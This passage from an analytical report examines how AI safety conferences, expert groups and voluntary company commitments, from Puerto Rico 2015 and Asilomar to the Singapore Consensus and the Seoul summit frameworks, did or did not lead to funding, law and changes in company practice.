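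The conference is more likely to have affected who got the money. Without it, Musk could have given the money to one of the few small organisations that already studied the subject. Instead, the institute held an open competition, backed by a letter that well-known AI professors had signed, and nearly 300 teams applied. Some would probably not have considered safety research otherwise. The best available estimate of what the competition added is the nine promising projects that depended on the grants, though this leaves out rejected applicants who pursued their ideas anyway.

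The sums soon looked small compared with later grants. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley, almost as much as Musk's share of the 37 grants, and in 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI. Howie Lempel, one of the officers who handled its contribution to the Puerto Rico grants, had been at the conference, so the meeting may have helped to draw Open Philanthropy in. But its staff were already looking into risks from AI, and they later doubted that the contribution had been worth so much of Lempel's time.

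Musk and another guest, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI in December 2015, but accounts of the company's origins usually start with a dinner in California that summer rather than with the Puerto Rico conference. The conference is slightly more likely to have influenced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper that described safety problems machine-learning researchers could start work on at once. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, though Christiano at least was already working on AI safety. A third, Dario Amodei, had helped choose the grant winners. Open Philanthropy thought that serving on the review panel might have increased his involvement in AI safety, but was not confident of this. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so even a small effect could have mattered a great deal, though nobody can measure it.

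Companies employ many of today's safety researchers and had a commercial reason to hire them, because customers want models that follow instructions. Most of the later growth would probably have happened without the conference. The conference seems to have brought some academic work forward, perhaps by a year or two, and made the subject more respectable among professors who might otherwise have left it to philosophers.

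### A study planned for a hundred years

Horvitz had meanwhile been planning a long programme that could build on its own archive, because he thought many of the questions from the AAAI panel were too big for a single study. In his 2014 memo on the idea, he explains that he chose a university as the most stable host. He approached Stanford early that year, and the university agreed in June. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which began in December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference.

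A standing committee with rotating members recruits a new panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. The first panel had to hurry because public interest in AI was growing faster than the committee had expected. Its 17 members drafted most of their text in one day, during a conference in February 2016. Grosz and Stone admit that, because of the rush, the panel represented fewer fields and countries than they wanted. The panel limited itself to life in North American cities up to 2030, which excluded military uses.

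The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, appeared in September 2021. Michael Littman, who chaired the panel, told The Brown Daily Herald that public discussion had moved from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use (*AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Its 12-person panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, found that investment in AI had outgrown earlier booms but that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). The panel also thought that developers could no longer rely so heavily on ever more data and computing power.

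Repeating the exercise lets later panels check earlier experts' beliefs against what has happened since. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel answered 12 standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's views. Grosz and Stone, who had led work on the first report, wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". In 2026, Wooldridge called powerful general-purpose tools an everyday reality, and his panel concluded that some risks once seen as science fiction were emerging. The AAAI panel had made no arrangement to repeat its own exercise.

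Five years is a long gap between reports, though. ChatGPT appeared 14 months after the second report, and governments then wrote their first rules for such systems and held several summits before the third. Wooldridge's panel warned readers that its work would be "out of date by the time you read it". The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI, partly fills the gap. It began within AI100, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is its ninth edition. The Index is probably more useful than the AI100 reports to a legislator who needs a current figure.

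There is little evidence that anyone acted on the panels' findings. Grosz and Stone say that the first report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office and the reports that followed. But the workshops ran from May to July 2016 and the panel published on 1 September, so the published report can't have influenced them, although panel members may have shared their ideas earlier. It could have influenced the White House reports that October. Grosz and Stone also mention that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017. That shows the report had made Stone a sought-after speaker, but not that it had affected the strategy.

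The first panel recommended more public and private money for research on AI's effects on society, but it had no money to give and did not address the recommendation to any particular agency or foundation. Horvitz's endowment pays for people to study AI and publish what they find, and the project has done that. We can also be more certain of its cause than of what led to the Puerto Rico grants, since Horvitz has said that he set it up because of the AAAI panel.

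### The Singapore Consensus

Ten years after Puerto Rico, Tegmark and Russell helped write another list of research priorities. This time a government hosted the meeting. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from China and the United States and staff of the leading AI companies. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that a recent summit in Paris had left the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show that they agreed.

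Before the meeting, an eight-person committee drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The draft combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, with more than a dozen other research agendas. The committee sent it to every participant and revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person. The final text came out 12 days after the meeting. Its contributors took part as individuals, so it did not bind their employers.

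Tegmark and colleagues divide the field into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how much harm an AI system could do, including secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening if it misbehaves. The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons may fall under development or control, depending on whether one counts the filter as part of the system.

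Some of this also appears in the 2015 text. Both texts explain verification as asking "did I build the system right?" and validation, or validity, as asking "did I build the right system?" Engineers had used versions of these questions for decades, so the shared wording is weaker evidence than it seems that the later text drew on the earlier one, even though Tegmark worked on both.

The 2025 text adds an argument for cooperation between rivals. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. AI companies and countries might likewise share some methods for testing models and managing their risks, which would give competitors little advantage. This is a sensible way to choose topics for joint work, although a company may not know in advance whether a safety method will also improve its product.

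So far the main user of the Consensus has been its host. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held a workshop to discuss the priorities with two partners and support from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the conference. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, lists 38 attendees. The authority then held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries.

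*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) is the revised list from that meeting. It takes society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse out of the section on control and makes it a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent no more access than its task requires. The report draws on what companies that build agents already do, so other developers could use parts of it immediately.

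The 2026 organisers said they wanted to drive public and private investment in safety research, and Casper and colleagues still hope the list will inform funding. No funder seems to have based a call for proposals on either edition. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment on 30 July 2025, just over three months after the first conference, but it used its own research agenda. The Singapore draft had drawn partly on the institute's priorities, so in this case the influence ran mostly from the funder to the meeting.

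The way the organisers reached agreement may be part of the problem. If a committee combines more than a dozen agendas and then asks 100 people what is missing, it will get a list that nearly everyone can accept but that leaves out very little, while a funder with $7 million needs to know what not to fund. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by identifying the most urgent work in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but each area still has several priorities and none has a budget.

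### A text, a funder and an organisation

The three meetings differed in what was ready when they ended.

| Meeting | Text | Funder | Organisation | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Interim report six months later | None until Horvitz's endowment in 2014 | None until Stanford agreed in 2014 | Three major reports and the annual AI Index |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Open letter and research priorities | Musk, within days | Future of Life Institute | 37 research projects in the first round |
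| Singapore, 2025 | Draft before the meeting, final version 12 days after | None for the research itself | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | A second conference and a revised list |

The text a meeting produced seems to have mattered least. Singapore's was the most carefully prepared and had support from both Chinese and American researchers, but no one has pointed to any research money it attracted. The Puerto Rico paper was looser, but it was good enough for a donor who already wanted to give. The institute still needed help to spend the money well. Lempel redesigned the budgets of several projects, and Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without his work.

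Each meeting's results depended largely on what someone was willing to fund. Horvitz funded expert panels, which produced reports; Musk funded research, which produced papers; and Singapore funded two conferences. Singapore could have set aside a small sum for projects on the list before the participants arrived, much as NIH had a committee in place to receive the biologists' recommendations in 1975. They would then have had to argue about which projects to fund, and might have found it harder to agree.

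## Drafting principles and getting governments to adopt them

Governments adopt principles more readily than research budgets because they can endorse principles without spending money or appointing anyone, but it is harder to tell whether anyone acts differently afterwards. In January 2017, two years after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. Thousands of people signed them, and the California legislature endorsed them. Over the next two years, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission each had a group of experts write similar principles. Parts of what these two groups wrote are now law, though few people outside AI policy have heard of either group.

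### How 23 principles won 90 percent support

The Future of Life Institute drafted a list of principles before the Asilomar meeting. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, listed many opinions on how to manage the technology, and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote some principles, added several more, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

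A threshold that high tends to favour weaker wording. In an invented example, 100 people consider three versions of a principle on autonomous weapons and may support as many as they like. One version calls for a treaty banning the weapons, and 72 people support it. Another would ban only weapons that kill without human approval, and 86 support it. The third says only that countries should avoid an arms race, and 97 support it. If a simple majority were enough, all three would pass and the organisers could publish the strongest. At 90 percent, 11 people can block any version, so only the weakest passes, even if most people would have preferred a treaty.

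Short principles are also more likely to meet the threshold. If 100 people vote on a principle with three clauses, and a different four people object to each clause, the principle fails with 88 percent support, even though each clause would have passed separately with 96 percent.

Although each of the 23 principles had 90 percent support, it is possible that nobody supported the whole list. Among 100 people, up to ten could have objected to each principle, for a total of as many as 230 objections, enough for each person to have rejected two.

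The principle reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The institute had taken a stronger position in 2015, when it published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. One would expect the threshold to soften principles in this way, but the institute's account of the meeting doesn't include the rejected versions, so the threshold may not have been the cause here.

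A principle can also get past 90 percent if people can read it differently. Under "Capability Caution", people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Two people who signed read it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but told the institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman machines were an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI would become "maximally capable" and to prepare for that.

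### Two resolutions in California

By March 2018 more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists signatories including research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, along with Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The researchers' signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

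That April, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the principles. It attracted 73 sponsors, and the state Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The institute announced that California had "unanimously adopted legislation".

That was a generous description. The final text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI and for public policy on it. ACR 215 therefore fully passes the test of wording, but the only action it requires is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author. A California resolution states the legislature's opinion and has no force of law, as Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains. The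 institute itself acknowledged that the principles created no enforceable policies.

In June 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, another Republican, Josh Hoover, tried again with ACR 96. According to the resolution's text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the count had by then reached 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. A staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), called it "virtually identical" to the 2018 resolution. No organisation, including the institute, registered support or opposition. The Assembly approved it by 74 votes to none. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee on 23 August, the last entry in the legislature's record, and never voted on it.

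On the same day, the state filed a rival resolution that had passed. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) backed President Biden's approach and the principles in the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Legislators may have thought one AI resolution was enough for the summer, or a committee may have been too busy to get to Hoover's. The failure of ACR 96 made no practical difference, because the 2018 endorsement still stood and the new resolution would have added nothing to it.

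### What the companies did

One principle asks teams developing AI to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another asks people to plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". In its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, the institute quoted the second principle and, as Blue and Hogan recount, complained that companies' planning had fallen short. Elon Musk signed both the principles and the letter, and announced a new AI company of his own that July.

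In June 2018 Google published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. The promise seems to have come more from employee protests than from the Asilomar list, which some of Google's leading researchers had signed. Thousands of employees had just objected to the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the promise directly addressed their complaint. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

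Principles might still influence engineers in ways that never reach the news. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 sets of guidelines, discusses an experiment on this. Researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from their line of work. Some had first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. Reading it made no significant difference to their answers. Reading a code once before a questionnaire is limited exposure, and people who help to write one may take it more seriously. Still, nobody has produced a case of a company that changed a decision because of the Asilomar principles.

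### Borrowing or convergence

The principles may have had more effect through the many documents that followed them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them released after 2016. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control. All 36 dealt with fairness in some way, and the more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes.

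Blue and Hogan write that the Asilomar principles set the agenda for later ones, citing Fjeld and colleagues. But a count of shared themes can't show whether one set of principles influenced another. If two documents both include safety and transparency, one may have copied the other, both may have copied a third, or their writers may have had the same obvious idea independently.

The agreement is also shallower than the counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Documents that called for transparency differed on what people should disclose, such as source code, a system's limits or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to want audits, while companies mostly proposed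 technical fixes.

The 10-litre limit in the recombinant DNA rules was good evidence of borrowing because it was so unusual. The Asilomar AI principles also contain unusual ideas. They address machines that improve or copy themselves, say superintelligence should serve all of humanity, and warn against assuming any limit on what AI can do. If later drafters had worked from the list, some of these ideas should have spread, but none appears among the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues identified. A few cases could be hidden in such broad categories, but a widely copied idea would have been hard to miss. The Asilomar list also never mentions bias or discrimination, which became two of the most common concerns in later documents.

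Governments had also started drafting AI principles before Asilomar. In April 2016, Japan presented the other G7 countries with eight proposed principles for AI research, including transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. Much of the other content in AI principles came from older sources. Medical ethics has used the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly since the 1970s, and data protection law had long dealt with privacy.

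Two lines of influence can be traced back to Asilomar. In 2018 a European project called AI4People reduced the 47 principles in six existing sets, including the Asilomar list, to five. Four were the principles of medical ethics, and the fifth was that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. The European Commission's expert group then drew on AI4People, but by that stage nothing recognisably from Asilomar was left.

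The other possible case of borrowing is in China. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues collected 27 sets of principles, including the Asilomar ones, for *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018). In May 2019, a Beijing research institute where Zeng led work on AI ethics published the Beijing AI Principles, which call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence. Both are among the rarer Asilomar themes, and Zeng had certainly read the list. This is the strongest evidence of borrowing, though Zeng had his own interest in the long-term future of AI and might have included both themes anyway.

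### The OECD's group and a definition

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form a group of experts to work out what principles on AI should contain. It recruited more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaigning organisations. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, at MIT and in Dubai. The committee, which consists of government officials, then negotiated the text. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted it as a formal Recommendation.

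The Recommendation has five principles, on growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. As ethical guidance, they are no more precise than the Asilomar list. The Recommendation also includes five pieces of advice for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in their jobs. An OECD Recommendation isn't legally binding, but members accept a political duty to try to follow it, and OECD staff report on whether they do.

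Less than three weeks later, ministers from the G20 countries met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted the G20 AI Principles. The G20 text states that it is drawn from the OECD's. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which belongs to the OECD. The speed owed a lot to Japan, which chaired the G20 that year and had been promoting such principles since 2016. Japan needed a text that many governments had already approved, and the OECD's had just become available.

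The group's most durable product was its definition of AI, which governments needed before they could agree on how to treat the technology. The experts started from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which describes an AI system as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The OECD's 2019 text calls an AI system a "machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by people and can produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

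Congress had already put a five-part definition of AI into a defence law in 2018. Without the OECD's definition, the drafters of the 2020 act would most likely have reused the 2018 one or written another, and American law would have defined AI differently from the law in other countries.

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, partly to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The new version covers "explicit or implicit objectives", because nobody writes down every goal such a system learns to pursue, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and the Council of Europe's convention on AI use nearly the same definition, but this time it is less clear who influenced whom. The European Parliament had put "explicit or implicit objectives" into its draft of the AI Act in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted the phrase, while officials in both places were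 trying to align their texts. The 2019 definition is therefore better evidence of what the expert group achieved.

California also adopted the newer version. A 2024 state law defines AI for several parts of the California code as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Legislators took this wording from the OECD, six years after they praised the Asilomar principles.

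### The European group and the AI Act

The European Commission announced in April 2018 that it would produce ethics guidelines for AI, and in June it appointed 52 experts to write them. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. At least two members had a connection with Asilomar: Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had signed the principles. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019.

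The guidelines set out seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, and a long list of questions for developers to ask about their own systems. The final text barely mentions the longer-term concerns on the Asilomar list. Superintelligence appears only in a footnote, with the comment that many people consider such concerns unrealistic.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the few ethicists in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. On the day the guidelines appeared, Metzinger wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that Ala-Pietilä had asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry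 representatives had then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. The published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

He had lost an argument and was angry about it, but the guidelines support what he said about the wording. The group had no 90 percent rule, but it needed a text that 52 people, many of them from companies, could endorse, and that seems to have had much the same effect.

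The Commission then used the guidelines to write a law. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Commission itself said that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The preamble of the final act, adopted in 2024, lists the group's seven requirements by name and in their original order. The preamble is not binding, but some of the group's language also went into the binding articles.

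| Subject | Expert text of 2019 | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| What AI produces | OECD: "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" | US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020: the same words |
| Talking to a machine | European guidelines: people have a right to be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" | AI Act, Article 50: providers must design systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" |
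| Stopping a machine | European guidelines: "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation" | AI Act, Article 14: "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" |

The stop button is the most convincing of the European parallels, because a legislator who wanted people to be able to halt a machine could have worded the requirement in many other ways. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine is weaker evidence, because California had passed a law against some undisclosed bots in 2018 and the idea was common by then.

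The act also restored some of the red lines. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The expert group had recommended a ban on mass scoring in a second report, in June 2019. The act did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used solely for military purposes. The EU can pass such laws by a qualified majority of governments and a vote in Parliament, so companies that disliked a ban could lobby against it but could not block it by refusing to sign.

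The EU would very probably have regulated AI without the group. Parliament had asked for legal rules on robotics in February 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president. The act's basic design, in which makers must show that risky products meet certain requirements before selling them, comes from older EU law on product safety. The experts contributed much of the content of those requirements for AI. They did not foresee the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added several years after the guidelines, or the code of practice that supports those rules.

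### Asilomar again, April 2026

On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Monterey research centre that belongs to Middlebury College, held a conference at Asilomar on AI in nuclear and biological security. More than 100 people came, including staff of leading AI companies, American nuclear weapons laboratories and several foreign ministries, according to the centre's own announcement, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). A Middlebury alumnus paid for the conference.

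Five of the organisers, acting as the conference's secretariat, adopted seven principles "on the basis of deliberations", without a vote by the participants, and published them on 18 June. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses "must" in the heading of all seven, whereas most of the 2017 principles use "should". Under the new principles, AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions, and countries should deploy new command systems only if these are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. AI companies should assess new capabilities before release and accept stronger oversight as the risks grow.

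Five people can agree on firmer language than 100 can, and they were also able to finish a coherent document. But nobody knows how many of the participants support it, and a foreign ministry official who attended can truthfully say they have not endorsed any of it.

Uptake has been slight, as one would expect after less than six months. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which it does not name, have endorsed the need for an ongoing process. But a company can support further meetings without accepting any of the seven principles. In May, before the principles came out, negotiators at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from their draft and then failed to agree on a final document. This shows how little agreement among governments the principles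 had to build on.

The United States, Britain and France had already stated the most specific principle, that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it for their two countries in November 2024. If more states now make the pledge, the Asilomar text is unlikely to be the cause. The demand for audits is less common, so a military rule that repeated it would be better evidence of the text's influence.

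*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standing forum in which AI developers and weapons experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The centre plans a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and a laboratory at Berkeley. The UN institute would give the organisers a route to diplomats, but it is a research body and cannot make rules.

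### Why some texts reached law

The OECD committee and the European Commission had both asked for the texts they received. Each already had a procedure for handling them, with staff to redraft the experts' work and a deadline for a decision. The Asilomar principles of 2017 reached legislators only because one assemblyman took an interest, and he chose a nonbinding measure.

California's legislature unanimously praised 23 principles in 2018 but created no legal duties. It created several seven years later, after the governor had asked experts for advice and needed to explain a veto. Gavin Newsom had rejected an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a small group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him on the most capable models. They reported in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener then expanded a bill to reflect their advice, and Newsom signed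 it that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Asking for expert advice does not guarantee that a government will act on it. Senate leaders organised the 2023 forums themselves, but the forums led to almost no legislation. Governments also commission experts when they are already inclined to act, so some of the apparent success of commissioned groups is due to the politicians who appointed them. The OECD definition is the best evidence that experts' work can have its own influence, because the US Congress used it without having asked for it.

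Congress could do so because a law on AI has to say what it covers, and using a definition that dozens of governments have accepted avoids an argument over the wording. Officials can also reuse a list of requirements or a sentence about a stop button. The 2017 principles never define AI, and few of them are specific enough for an inspector to tell whether a company has complied. To enforce "Shared Prosperity", an official would have had to decide who owed what to whom, and the participants would have struggled to reach 50 percent agreement on that, let alone 90 percent.

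## Getting AI companies to make promises, and checking whether they keep them

The researchers who signed the Asilomar principles could not make promises on their employers' behalf. Since 2023 governments have asked the companies for promises. Officials usually agree on a text with the companies in private before a meeting begins. The companies then sign together, so each knows that its rivals are taking on similar burdens, and everyone can see which companies have not signed. The host may also set a deadline, preferably at a later summit where ministers and journalists will notice which companies have missed it.

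### The promises of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an announcement archived by AGORA. In July the four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July.

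The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to identify AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House set no deadline and appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept these promises.

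In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked two years later whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

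The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes average 17.) But Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything undisclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret. The highest average, 92 percent for identifying AI-made content, is too high because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of these got full marks for having nothing to label.

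The scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, and they can't show what the companies would have done without the White House's involvement. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but any company selling a product would do that anyway. Sharing non-public information with the government has a less obvious commercial benefit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for that, because they had signed testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute.

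Governments had asked for such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their models to testers before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The agreement did not specify how early a company must hand over a model or how much of it testers could see. Access later improved. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The summit probably deserves part of the credit because it helped launch the British institute, but the companies' promise was not enough on its own to secure access.

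### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, so the negotiators must have finished most of their work before the summit began. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu.

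Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. A company had to explain how it would assess severe risks, at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below those thresholds. It also had to explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

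This was much more specific than anything the companies had promised in 2023, but each company still chose its own thresholds. It could also keep commercially sensitive details from the public, and it could change its approach later as long as it published its reasons.

The Seoul text borrowed from the American one. Its paragraph on best practice lists the eight White House commitments in their original order, and some of the wording is the same, including the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Seoul text may in turn have influenced Chinese companies. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed domestic safety commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language of these commitments similar to Seoul's.

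### Who published, and when

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies after the 10 February 2025 deadline. Six had met the commitments in full, four in part, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F.

The deadline clearly had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the eight days ending on 10 February, and companies with such different products and legal departments would hardly have finished so close together by chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, so they would have had them without it. xAI published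 only a draft, which it said it would revise within three months, but the revision took six.

Progress stopped after the deadline. Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to twenty. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing. Ten of the twelve frameworks came from the original sixteen companies, the same number that had published at least something by February. So it seems that no original signatory that missed the deadline caught up in the next nine months.

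Those companies faced few consequences for missing it. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists new signatories added in February 2025 but no removals. Some of the companies that missed it were also far from building the most advanced models, so they had less to write about and fewer people asking for it.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

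The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

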